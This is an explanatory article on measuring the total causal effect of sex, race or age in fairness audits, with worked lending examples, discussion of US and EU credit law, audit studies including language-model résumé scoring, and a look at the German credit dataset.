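# Measuring the Total Causal Effect of Sex, Race or Age in Fairness Audits

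## What a causal audit measures that a gap in outcomes does not

A fairness audit examines whether people fare differently under a decision process, such as lending, hiring or sentencing, according to a *sensitive attribute* such as sex, race or age. The *outcome* it compares between groups can be a decision (the bank grants the loan) or a later event (the borrower repays it). Most audits compare rates, such as the shares of men and women who get a loan. A causal audit also estimates how much of the difference the attribute itself causes, and by which routes. Its methods come from causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with the effects of actions, and it usually has to rely on records of a process in which nobody ran an experiment. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that American anti-discrimination law often requires a plaintiff to show a strong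 causal connection between a practice and a disparity.

### The observed gap

García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, examined more than 30 million US applications for home-purchase loans from 2018 to 2024. Lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of White applicants.

Write A for the sensitive attribute, with A=1 for the advantaged group and A=0 for the disadvantaged group, and write Y=1 for the favourable outcome, here an approved loan. The *observed gap* is then

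observed gap = P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0)

where the vertical bar reads "among". For these mortgages it is 87.9 − 72.8 = 15.1 percentage points. With this coding a positive number always means that the advantaged group does better. Authors who code a denial as Y=1 get the opposite sign, so anyone comparing published audits should check the coding first. The literature also calls the observed gap the total variation or the demographic parity difference.

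Several things could contribute to the 15.1-point gap. Lenders may treat Black applicants worse than White applicants whose files are identical. The files may also differ in income or debt, and race may have shaped those differences through schools and employers long before anyone applied for a loan. The groups may also differ in ways that race did not cause. Any mixture of these is consistent with a gap of that size. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that purely statistical measures cannot separate the mechanisms behind a gap, even with unlimited records.

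### Setting the attribute instead of observing it

The expression P(Y=1 | A=1) describes the people who happen to belong to the advantaged group. Causal inference adds a different expression, P(Y=1 | do(A=1)), which describes a hypothetical. Take the whole population of applicants, give every one of them the value A=1, and let everything that depends on the attribute adjust, while whatever came before the attribute stays as it was. P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is the share of this altered population who would get a loan. Doing the same with A=0 and subtracting gives the *total effect*:

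total effect = P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0))

The total effect compares outcomes for the same people under two values of the attribute, so it excludes group differences that the attribute did not cause. The observed gap includes any such differences because it compares two different sets of people.

Plečko and Bareinboim concede that nobody sets anyone's race or sex in this way, but they argue that the quantity still has a definite meaning given a causal model, which states what each variable depends on.

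### Causal graphs

A *causal graph* outlines such a model. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first may directly influence the second. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption because it rules out any direct influence, while drawing one assumes little because the influence may turn out to be zero. Three small patterns in the graph account for most of what goes right or wrong in an audit.

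A *confounder* is a common cause of the attribute and the outcome. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, treat birthplace as a confounder for race because segregation ties a person's race to where they were born. Birthplace can also affect lending decisions. Suppose a bank's northern branch approves 80% of its applicants and its southern branch 40%, whatever their group, and everyone applies where they were born. If 75% of the advantaged group but only 25% of the disadvantaged group come from the north, the groups' approval rates are 70% and 50%. The observed gap is 20 points, but the total effect is zero, because changing an applicant's group while keeping their birthplace the same would not change the branch's decision.

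A *mediator* is a variable through which the attribute affects the outcome, such as income in lending. If employers pay women less than men for the same work and a bank bases approval on income, sex affects approval through income. The total effect includes this influence even if the bank applies the same rule to everyone.

A *collider* is a variable that two others influence, and selecting people by it creates an association between those two. Loan approval is a collider when the outcome of interest is repayment. Suppose half the applicants in each group have savings, and a lender approves everyone in the advantaged group but only people with savings in the disadvantaged group. Half of the borrowers in the advantaged group and all of those in the disadvantaged group then have savings. The disadvantaged group will repay better, although group membership has no influence on anyone's ability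 to repay. This problem can arise in real data because repayment records, such as the sample of 1970s German bank loans on which fairness researchers often test their methods, cover only people who got a loan.

An auditor should compare people with the same value of a confounder, but not of a mediator or a collider. Comparing people with the same value of a mediator removes part of the effect under study, and doing so with a collider creates an association that was not there. A table of approvals by group and income looks just like a table of approvals by group and birthplace, so the auditor has to know how the variables came about to tell which pattern applies.

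### The gap splits into a total effect and a spurious part

Whatever the attribute did not cause is the *spurious part* of the gap:

observed gap = total effect + spurious part

Plečko and Bareinboim prove this as a decomposition in which the spurious part has a form of its own:

spurious part = [P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | do(A=1))] − [P(Y=1 | A=0) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0))]

Each bracket measures how much better the actual members of a group fare than the whole population would if everyone belonged to that group. In the example of the two branches, with groups of equal size, the bank would approve 60% of the population whichever group everyone belonged to. The brackets are therefore 70 − 60 = 10 and 50 − 60 = −10, and the spurious part is 10 − (−10) = 20 points, which is the whole gap.

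The spurious part can also be negative and hide an effect. Suppose the geography is reversed, so that 25% of the advantaged group and 75% of the disadvantaged group come from the north. Both branches favour the advantaged group by 20 points, with approval rates of 100% against 80% in the north and 60% against 40% in the south. Each group then has an overall approval rate of 70%. The total effect is 20 points but the observed gap is zero, so an audit based only on the gap would pass this bank.

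### Direct and indirect effects

The total effect combines all the ways the attribute affects the outcome. An auditor may want to know how much of that effect runs through a given mediator, such as income, and how much does not. The table describes an invented lender. We assume that nothing influences both group membership and the other variables, and that no unrecorded factor influences both income and approval.

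| Group | Approved if income is high | Approved if income is low | Share with high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged (A=1) | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Disadvantaged (A=0) | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Let W be income, W(a) the income an applicant would have with the attribute set to a, and Y(a) the outcome with the attribute set to a. Then P(Y(1)=1) is the same as P(Y=1 | do(A=1)). Here P(Y(1)=1) is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, and P(Y(0)=1) is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%, so the total effect is 36 percentage points.

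Splitting it takes a stranger quantity, Y(1, W(0)). This is the outcome for an applicant whom the lender treats as a member of the advantaged group, but whose income is what it would have been in the disadvantaged group. Theorists call it a *nested counterfactual*, because one hypothetical (the income) sits inside another (the lender's decision). No applicant is ever in this position, but the table allows the calculation: the advantaged group's approval rates combined with the disadvantaged group's incomes give 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. Then

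direct effect = P(Y(1, W(0))=1) − P(Y(0)=1) = 66 − 38 = 28 points

indirect effect = P(Y(1)=1) − P(Y(1, W(0))=1) = 74 − 66 = 8 points

and the two add up to the total effect. Plečko and Bareinboim use the same quantities under the names natural direct and natural indirect effect. They measure the indirect effect in the reverse direction, from A=1 to A=0, so a minus sign appears in their version of the sum.

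The direction of the comparison affects the size of the indirect effect as well as its sign. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) defines the indirect effect in the opposite direction, as P(Y(0, W(1))=1) − P(Y(0)=1). With this definition, direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but not in general. For the invented lender, the formula gives an indirect effect of 42 − 38 = 4 points. Adding the direct effect of 28 gives 32, while the total effect is 36. The two differ because a high income raises the chance of approval by 40 points in the advantaged group but only 20 in the disadvantaged group, so the effect of closing the income difference depends on which group's approval rates one uses. An audit that reports an indirect effect should also give its formula.

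Very different conduct can produce the same total effect. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with simplified models of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In the first model, the university ignores sex and admits 80% of applicants to science departments and 10% of applicants to arts departments. Because 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the sciences, the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women. In the second model, the department makes no difference, and the university admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap and the total effect are 14 points in both models, but the effect is entirely indirect in the first, through the choice of department, and entirely direct in the second. Their framework connects the direct effect to the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits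 using the attribute in the decision, and the other routes to disparate impact, which covers neutral rules with unequal results.

The same distinction applies to regression studies of lending. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential mortgage records from 2018 and 2019 and found that lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the White rate. About 2 percentage points of the difference remained after they held constant the credit score, the ratios of debt to income and of loan to property value, other risk factors and the recommendation of automated underwriting software. García and Garriga, whose public data contain no credit scores, found a gap of 7.8 points after accounting for the lender and the applicant's finances. Both figures are closest to a direct effect and probably overstate it, because Bhutta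 and colleagues present evidence that risk factors missing even from their own records explain some of the 2 points.

Neither figure estimates the total effect of race. Bhutta and colleagues write that the differences in credit risk can be traced in part to discrimination elsewhere, for example in the labour market. Any part of those differences that race caused contributes to the total effect, which could be many times larger than 2 points and still be consistent with the study. Rho and colleagues introduce counterfactual fairness by imagining a loan applicant whose race changes while all other attributes stay the same. This thought experiment also concerns only the direct effect.

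Published splits into direct and indirect effects need some care. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) classifies 23% of a racial gap in New York mortgage denials (17.0% against 9.5% in 2022) as direct and 77% as running through debt, income, loan size and credit score. The 77% is weak evidence about New York lenders for two reasons. The paper treats the raw gap as the total effect, although its own graph contains neighbourhood characteristics that precede race and would make part of the gap spurious. It also fills in rejected applicants' missing credit scores from the lenders' stated reasons for rejecting them, so the credit score, a supposed cause of the denial, is partly a record of it.

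### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among dozens of variables is hard work. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the *standard fairness model*, that asks only for a sorting of the variables into four groups:

- the sensitive attribute, A;
- the confounders, Z, which the attribute does not influence;
- the mediators, W, which the attribute may influence;
- the outcome, Y.

The attribute and the confounders may each influence the mediators and the outcome, and the mediators may influence the outcome. Unrecorded causes may link the attribute and the confounders. Otherwise, the model assumes that no *hidden common cause*, an unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones, connects one group of variables with another. The arrows among the confounders (Z) and among the mediators (W) need not be drawn, because they make no difference to the population-wide effects.

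Their example is COMPAS, a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Race is the attribute, age and gender are confounders, earlier offences and the degree of the current charge are mediators, and the score is the outcome. Age does not cause race, but the model still treats it as a confounder because defendants of different races differ in age for reasons outside the data. Plečko (2026) extends the model in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* to racial differences in survival after admission to intensive care.

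An effect is *identified* when all models with the same graph and the same distribution of recorded data give it the same value. This definition assumes unlimited data, so an estimate of an identified effect may still have a wide margin of error in a small sample. Under the standard fairness model, the total, direct and indirect effects are all identified. The total effect can be calculated by comparing groups within levels of the confounders.

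If hidden common causes are allowed, the data may identify the total effect but not how it divides into direct and indirect effects. Suppose 60% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group have high incomes, nothing confounds the effect of group membership on lending, and loans go to exactly the people with high incomes. If the lender decides by income alone, the 20-point effect is wholly indirect. But the lender may instead ignore income and judge by family wealth, which is not recorded, with a lower threshold for the advantaged group. If the same two wealth thresholds also determine who earns a high income, the records are identical but the effect is wholly direct.

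Identification also assumes that the variables have been sorted correctly into confounders and mediators. Berarducci and colleagues built a program that applies the standard fairness model automatically, and ran it on the Adult data, American census records that show whether a person earns more than $50,000. With education as the confounder and weekly hours as the mediator, men had an advantage of about 19 percentage points, of which about 16 were a direct effect of sex. With family relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the gap was about 17 points, but 97% of it was spurious. That left a total effect of half a point, which they interpret as no substantial discrimination.

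Neither classification is easy to defend. Sex may well influence how much education people get, which the model does not allow for a confounder. The relationship field is harder to defend, because its categories include "husband" and "wife", and which of the two applies depends largely on a married person's sex. If that field were treated as a mediator, most of the 17 points would probably count as a total effect of sex.

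## Defining the effect: which attribute, as seen by whom, on which outcome

The two runs on the Adult data disagreed because they classified the recorded variables differently. Before classifying variables, an auditor chooses which outcome and population to study, whether to measure the whole effect or only part of it, and what it would mean for an applicant's sex or race to be different. Data cannot settle these choices. An auditor who makes them after seeing the results can unintentionally favour the definition that gives the expected answer.

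### The outcome

In a lending audit, the outcome could be the score a model gives the applicant, the lender's decision to approve or refuse the loan, or whether an approved borrower repays. An effect of sex on the decision is evidence about the lender. An effect of sex on repayment is mostly evidence about borrowers' circumstances, such as women's wages and job security, although the lender also affects repayment through the interest rate and loan size. Neither lower nor equal repayment by women shows whether the lender treats them fairly. In the Adult data, the outcome is a person's earnings, which no single decision-maker controls.

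The effect of an attribute on decisions depends on the cutoff as well as on the effect on scores. Suppose being a woman lowers an applicant's score by 10 points, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 600. If 3% of women would otherwise have scored between 600 and 609, their approval rate falls by 3 percentage points. If the lender moves the cutoff and 12% of women would otherwise have scored less than 10 points above the new one, the rate falls by 12 percentage points, although the model has not changed. An audit of a score should therefore also report the effect on decisions at the cutoff in use.

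Economists sometimes judge lending decisions indirectly by looking at repayment, an idea usually credited to Gary Becker. If a lender holds women to a stricter standard than men, the women who only just qualify should repay more reliably than the men who only just qualify. This reasoning applies to borrowers at the margin, but the average repayment rate over all borrowers is easier to get from loan records, and it can differ between the sexes even when the standard is the same.

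### The population

Choosing repayment as the outcome limits the audit to accepted borrowers, which creates the collider problem described earlier. Studying decisions on all applicants avoids that problem, but applicants are also a selected group.

Suppose half the people who want a loan in each group have high incomes, and a lender approves 90% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of the rest, whatever their group. Everyone in the advantaged group who wants a loan applies. In the disadvantaged group only people with high incomes apply, because branch staff discourage the others. The lender then approves 60% of advantaged applicants and 90% of disadvantaged applicants, a gap of −30 points (advantaged minus disadvantaged). Among all who wanted a loan, 60% of the advantaged group and 45% of the disadvantaged group get one, a gap of +15 points. The lender's application records show only the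 first gap. An audit should state at what stage people enter its population and what could have kept others out.

### Total or direct effect

Economists have mostly studied direct effects, such as bias in an employer's or lender's preferences or beliefs. Most field experiments also estimate direct effects. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, object that this leaves out how discrimination in other decisions affects the one under study. Their 2022 draft gives an example from hiring. Suppose discrimination in policing gives Black people more criminal records than equally qualified White people. An employer who applies the same rule about criminal records to everyone will then reject more of the Black applicants. The direct effect of race on the employer's decision is zero, but these applicants still lose the job because of their race. Bohren and colleagues call this systemic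 discrimination.

This is the strongest argument for measuring the total effect. A person disadvantaged by several institutions bears the combined harm, yet every institution can pass an audit that holds the earlier harm constant. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) discusses a two-stage hiring example from the same work, in which the second stage treats men and women equally but systemic discrimination still occurs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a first manager gives a good reference to 60% of men and 40% of equally able women, and a second manager hires 50% of people with a good reference and 10% of people without one. The second manager ignores sex but hires 34% of the men and 26% of the women. The second manager would have to favour women to undo the first manager's bias.

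Bohren and colleagues define total discrimination as the sum of direct and systemic discrimination, comparing people with the same underlying qualification. The total depends on when one measures that qualification. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024) applies their split to the earnings of participants in a programme and estimates a total penalty for race of $3,740 a year, of which $2,230 is direct and $1,510 is systemic. The calculation treats qualification as earning potential before birth and assumes that it is equal for everyone, so every later difference in background counts as discrimination. Someone who measured qualification at 18 would treat differences in schooling as given and probably get a smaller total.

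The case for the direct effect starts from responsibility, since a bank controls its own rules but not what employers pay. If two banks apply the same income rule, the one in the town with more discriminatory employers will show the larger total effect, which seems an odd basis for judging the bank. Income also affects whether a borrower can repay, and a lender that ignored it could harm the people it meant to help. Some of the differences in occupation and hours between men and women may reflect their own preferences, and not everyone regards such differences as an injustice to correct.

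Direct effects also have a weakness, because their size depends on which mediators the auditor chooses to hold constant, and each additional one tends to shrink the effect. If a lender scores people by postcode, first name and shopping habits, an auditor who holds all three constant could find no direct effect of race at all.

An auditor can avoid the all-or-nothing choice by sorting the mediators into classes. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), a study of software that scores job applicants, classes education and work experience as qualifications that an employer may use, and name and address as stand-ins for the applicant's group. It estimates the effect that passes through each class. Because the two classes can influence each other, the estimates depend on which one the calculation changes first, so the study averages the results from both orders. The paper stresses that other ways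 of sorting the mediators would also be reasonable, and that whether a path is fair is a normative question. An audit that reports the paths separately lets readers who disagree about income or occupation calculate their own totals.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in late 2026

Plečko and Bareinboim match the direct effect to disparate treatment and the other routes to disparate impact, which is useful but only approximate. Disparate treatment usually depends on the decider's intention, whereas a direct effect is a difference in outcomes that may have arisen without any such intention. In a disparate impact case, the alleged cause is a practice, such as a minimum income, so the relevant comparison is between the lender's results with and without it. A total effect is instead the effect of the attribute under the lender's existing practices. An auditor can connect the two by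 estimating the total effect under the current rule and again under an alternative. A rule with a large disparate impact can still be lawful if the business needs it, so Plečko and Bareinboim propose measuring the part of a disparity that business necessity does not cover.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, widened in 1976, prohibits creditors from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, referred from 1977 to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, removed the test in a final rule of April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). It wrote instead that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

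The CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits their purpose. The CFPB finds no such language in ECOA, which forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited basis. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the 1977 version, had relied on committee reports in which members of Congress endorsed the effects test. The CFPB considers such reports too weak to outweigh the text. It also worries that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will start to consider race or sex to avoid them. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments were opposed, and many argued that the text does support the effects test and that the test matters more as lenders adopt complex automated systems.

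The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. In its complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the rule breaks with fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), so the amended regulation has been in force since 21 July 2026. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

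CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, the official interpretation of Regulation B, prohibits neutral criteria only where they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. In an audit of ordinary consumer credit, an effect that runs wholly through income is therefore not, at present, evidence of a breach of Regulation B, but a direct effect of sex or race may be. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has held to cover disparate impact, although a 2025 executive order commits the federal government to using disparate-impact liability as little as possible.

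The rules for age are different. Under the same interpretation, a lender may use age directly in a statistically sound scoring system as long as it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. A direct effect of age that disadvantages 25-year-olds can therefore be lawful even though the same effect of sex would not be. When loan officers judge applications individually, they may consider age only to assess something else, such as how long an applicant's income will last before retirement.

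The April rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe the lender would refuse them, or offer worse terms, because of a characteristic such as race. In the earlier example, the staff who told people not to bother would break the ban only if they gave that impression, and the application records would not show what they said.

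European Union law covers both direct and indirect discrimination. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), which concerns men and women as customers for goods and services, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably on grounds of sex than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow comparison with a hypothetical person, much as a causal model does. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. For consumer credit, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) requires member states to ensure that the conditions for getting a loan do not discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race and age. Lenders may still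 offer different conditions where objective criteria justify them. National laws under the directive had to apply from 20 November 2026.

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but the duties for such stand-alone systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has allowed companies to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and requires the company to delete the sensitive data afterwards. It also forbids passing the data to other parties, which seems to rule out simply sending them to an outside auditor. European data protection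 law counts racial or ethnic origin as sensitive in this sense, but not sex or age. An auditor of race in Europe therefore faces a legal obstacle that an auditor of sex does not.

### What it means to change someone's sex or race

Defining the total effect assumes that a person could have had a different value of the attribute. The statistician Paul Holland denied this for characteristics such as sex and race in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), which popularized the motto "no causation without manipulation". On his account, coaching can cause a student to do well in an exam, because her teacher might not have coached her. Saying that she did well because she is a woman describes an association, because being a woman is an attribute of hers and nobody could have given her a different sex.

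Greiner and Rubin, in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), accept the requirement that a treatment be something one can alter, but define the treatment as the perceived trait instead of the trait itself. An auditor can alter a loan officer's perception of an applicant's sex, for example by changing the name on the form. The effect begins when the officer first perceives the trait, so the auditor may hold constant anything settled before then.

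Studying the bank's perception of sex, rather than sex itself, changes the role of some variables. Income is a mediator for the total effect of sex, but the applicant already had it before the bank saw the form, so an auditor studying the bank's perception can safely hold it constant. Information that the bank gathers later, such as the answers to extra questions that an officer asked only women, is a mediator of the perception's effect. If an audit names the attribute but not the perceiver, two auditors can adjust for different variables and both describe their result as the effect of sex.

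In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Sen and Wasow treat race as a composite of elements such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood, religion and class position, some of which can change or vary. Under this approach, a researcher can expose decision-makers to one racial cue and record how they react, or can compare members of the same group who differ in a single element, for instance by following people of one race who move to different neighbourhoods. Either study gives the effect of one element, and the effects of the elements need not add up to an effect of race.

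Kohler-Hausmann goes further in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), arguing that race is not a treatment that could be switched while the rest of the person stays the same. Race consists of social relations and meanings, she argues, and without them there is no race left to vary. On her view, calling a difference in treatment discriminatory already requires an account of what the category is and why the treatment wrongs its members, which an experiment cannot supply. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to causal graphs. An arrow from sex to another variable presupposes that the two are separate and that sex acts on the other variable. If that variable is part of what makes up sex as a social category, the arrow misdescribes the relation. In the Berkeley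 example, part of being a woman in a society may be that people expect her to prefer the arts to the sciences. Holding the choice of department constant would then remove some of the sex difference itself.

One reply is that a causal statement can be meaningful even when no one could carry out the manipulation. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or Is It the Soda?* (2018), Pearl argues that an expression with do() takes its meaning from the causal model. His example is the moon, which affects the tides although no one can move it. Plečko and Bareinboim rely on the same idea. This is a better reply to Holland than to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that a model with sex or race as a separate variable describes anything real.

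In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables* (2014), VanderWeele and Robinson consider a hypothetical change to something that a policy could alter, instead of to race. They ask how much of a gap would remain if the disadvantaged group had the advantaged group's distribution of, say, income. At the invented lender of the previous section, giving both groups the same income distribution would shrink the gap from 36 points to 32. This calculation does not require imagining anyone as a different race, but it still needs a defensible causal account of income and lending, and it does not estimate the total effect of race.

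The objections are stronger for some attributes than for others. Chance largely determines sex at conception, so almost nothing influences both a person's sex and their credit decades later. In a complete birth cohort, the observed gap between men and women would therefore be close to the total effect of being born male or female, whatever social processes produced it. Race is different because people inherit it from parents whose wealth and address also shape their children's lives. An audit removes the influence of parental wealth if it treats that wealth as a confounder, but if parental wealth is part of what makes up race, removing it discards part of the effect the audit is meant to measure. We cannot tell from the data which description is right, and the total effect of race can differ greatly between them.

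The effect of age is also hard to define because a change in age can mean two things. In records from 1973, a 50-year-old was born in 1923 and a 25-year-old in 1948. Setting the younger person's age to 50 could mean that they were born in 1923, with different schooling and a war in early adulthood, or that they lived another 25 years, into a different economy. Records from a single year cannot separate the effect of getting older from that of belonging to an earlier generation, so auditors who use them should state that the age effect they report combines the two.

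### Experiments that randomise a signal

A researcher cannot assign sex or race at random but can assign a signal of it. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among White or among Black Americans, so the names were unrelated to anything else on the résumés. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. Bohren and colleagues class this as a study of the causal effect of perceived race with other characteristics held fixed.

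*Audits as Evidence* (2019) defines discrimination for a single job in the same terms, as a difference in the chance of a callback between the two kinds of name. Such experiments give much better evidence about employers in general than about any one of them. If an employer calls back 10% of applicants with White-sounding names and 5% of those with Black-sounding names, and the researcher sends two applications of each kind, the employer calls nobody in 73% of trials, and the researcher learns nothing about that job.

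Language models do not have this limitation, because a researcher can submit as many résumés as the budget allows. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had several widely used models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with names and qualifications assigned at random. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower than comparable White men. At a given hiring threshold, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

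The random assignment identifies the effect of the *signal* on this decider. It does not identify the total effect of sex or race, because the researcher gives both groups the same qualifications and so removes every difference that sex or race produced earlier in life. The invented lender makes this concrete. Suppose an auditor sends it applications in which only the name differs, and the lender reacts to the name exactly as it reacts to the group. The result then depends on which incomes the auditor writes into the files:

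| Incomes in the auditor's files | Approved, advantaged name | Approved, disadvantaged name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| All low | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 40% high, as in the disadvantaged group | 66% | 38% | 28 points |
| 60% high, as in the advantaged group | 74% | 42% | 32 points |

The total effect at this lender is 36 points. An auditor could get that figure by making 80% of the files high-income, but the match would be a coincidence, since neither group has that share of high-income applicants. The third row equals the direct effect calculated earlier because its files have the incomes of the disadvantaged group. Auditors who publish this kind of audit should therefore describe their files and state which real applicants the files resemble.

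The result also depends on what officers infer from the name. If one officer in four does not notice the implied race and treats both versions alike, the measured difference falls from 28 points to 21. A name may suggest social class or age as well as race, in which case the experiment measures the combined effect of these impressions.

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that researchers cannot readily audit jobs filled through personal contacts, and that manual jobs more often require applying in person, where an invented résumé is no use. Each experiment also covers a single episode, such as one job search or credit application, while discrimination can build up over a lifetime. Bohren and colleagues designed an *iterated audit* to capture some of this accumulation. In one of their two field experiments with it, racial discrimination grew over successive rounds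 of hiring.

### Résumés that keep their natural differences

Yu and colleagues built *PopResume* to estimate the effects that randomising names removes. They argue that inserting a name into a finished résumé breaks the links that exist in the population between a person's sex or race and their education, experience and address. They instead generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, starting each from the sex, race, age, state and education of a real respondent to a large US census survey. They gave each profile years of experience based on a long-running household survey, a first name typical of the person's sex and age, and a surname typical of their race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé.

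Four language models scored the résumés as text, and four models that can read images scored them as pictures, with and without a computer-generated photograph. Each model rated the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. With five occupations, three formats, two attributes (sex and race) and four models for each format, there were 120 cases. In 6 of them, direct and indirect effects in opposite directions offset each other, so the total effect was indistinguishable from zero. An audit based on the total effect alone would have passed those systems. In another 6 cases the only clear path ran through qualifications, and in 6 more only through name and address. In 53 cases the effect ran through both of these paths.

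Yu and colleagues also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not mention the applicant's sex or race and had no photograph. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute from other details and used it. That result is hard to interpret because a model receives only the résumé, and the applicant's sex can affect a résumé of this kind only through the name, address, education and experience, all of which count as mediators. Any inference from a name should therefore appear as an effect through the name. Some of the reported direct effect probably arises because the analysis merges categories in variables that have very many, presumably including names, and so loses information the models had. It is also hard to estimate how a model would score men with typically female names, because there are few of them. A photograph is a more convincing route for a direct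 effect, because none of the mediators covers it. Adding one noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons with the randomised experiments, because identical model behaviour can be classified differently. A researcher who swaps names treats the name as a stand-in for the group and reports its effect as discrimination against the group. In *PopResume* the name is a mediator, so its effect counts as part of the indirect effect.

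*PopResume* does not measure the total effect of sex over a working life either. Its profiles come from people who already work in the relevant occupation, so the résumés cannot reflect any influence of sex on who enters it. In a job few women enter, that influence may be the larger part of the effect. The scores also have no hiring cutoff, so they do not show how many people would lose an interview. The models Yu and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are well behind those now in use, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current software.

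## Checking the data: what the German credit records contain

After choosing an attribute, an outcome and a population, an auditor still has to check that the records contain them. The German credit dataset describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. It is poorly suited to an audit of sex and lending because it contains no refused applicants and no usable record of sex, and bad loans are far more common in it than they were at the bank.

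### From a loan file to a benchmark

Each row gives 20 characteristics of a loan and its borrower, such as the loan's duration and purpose and the borrower's savings and age. A final column marks the loan as good (700 rows) or bad (300 rows). Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, trace the file to Walter Häußler, who used it in the late 1970s for a doctoral thesis on credit scoring. They think the lender was Hypo Bank, where Häußler worked. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg probably passed the file to Statlog, a European research project on classification methods. In 1994 it reached the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, where most researchers have found it since. The entry there, *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), lists the codes but not the period or the bank.

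Fabris and colleagues examined 558 papers on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021, and 35 of them used the German data. Only the Adult census data and the COMPAS data appeared more often. They attribute this to a few influential early papers that gave later researchers a reason to use the same datasets. The German data also come from a real lender, appear to record sensitive attributes, and show different repayment rates for different groups.

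The file's defects matter less for some uses than for others. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), a study of mismatches between people's descriptions of themselves and the data that represent them, uses the file because it has a single realistic task and a manageable number of features. It considers the age of the data and the surplus of bad loans less of a problem for that purpose than for credit scoring. Defects are a bigger problem for a causal audit, because its conclusions depend on what each code means and how people came to be in the file.

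### A good loan is one the borrower repaid on time

The last column of the data records what happened after the bank had lent the money. The 1994 entry describes the data as classifying people as good or bad credit risks, which could be mistaken for the bank's assessment of applicants. In the corrected edition, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a loan is good if the borrower complied with the contract. Fabris and colleagues specify that a good borrower paid every instalment on time, while "bad" covers everything from late payment to default. Someone who was once a few weeks late may therefore have the same label as someone who stopped paying.

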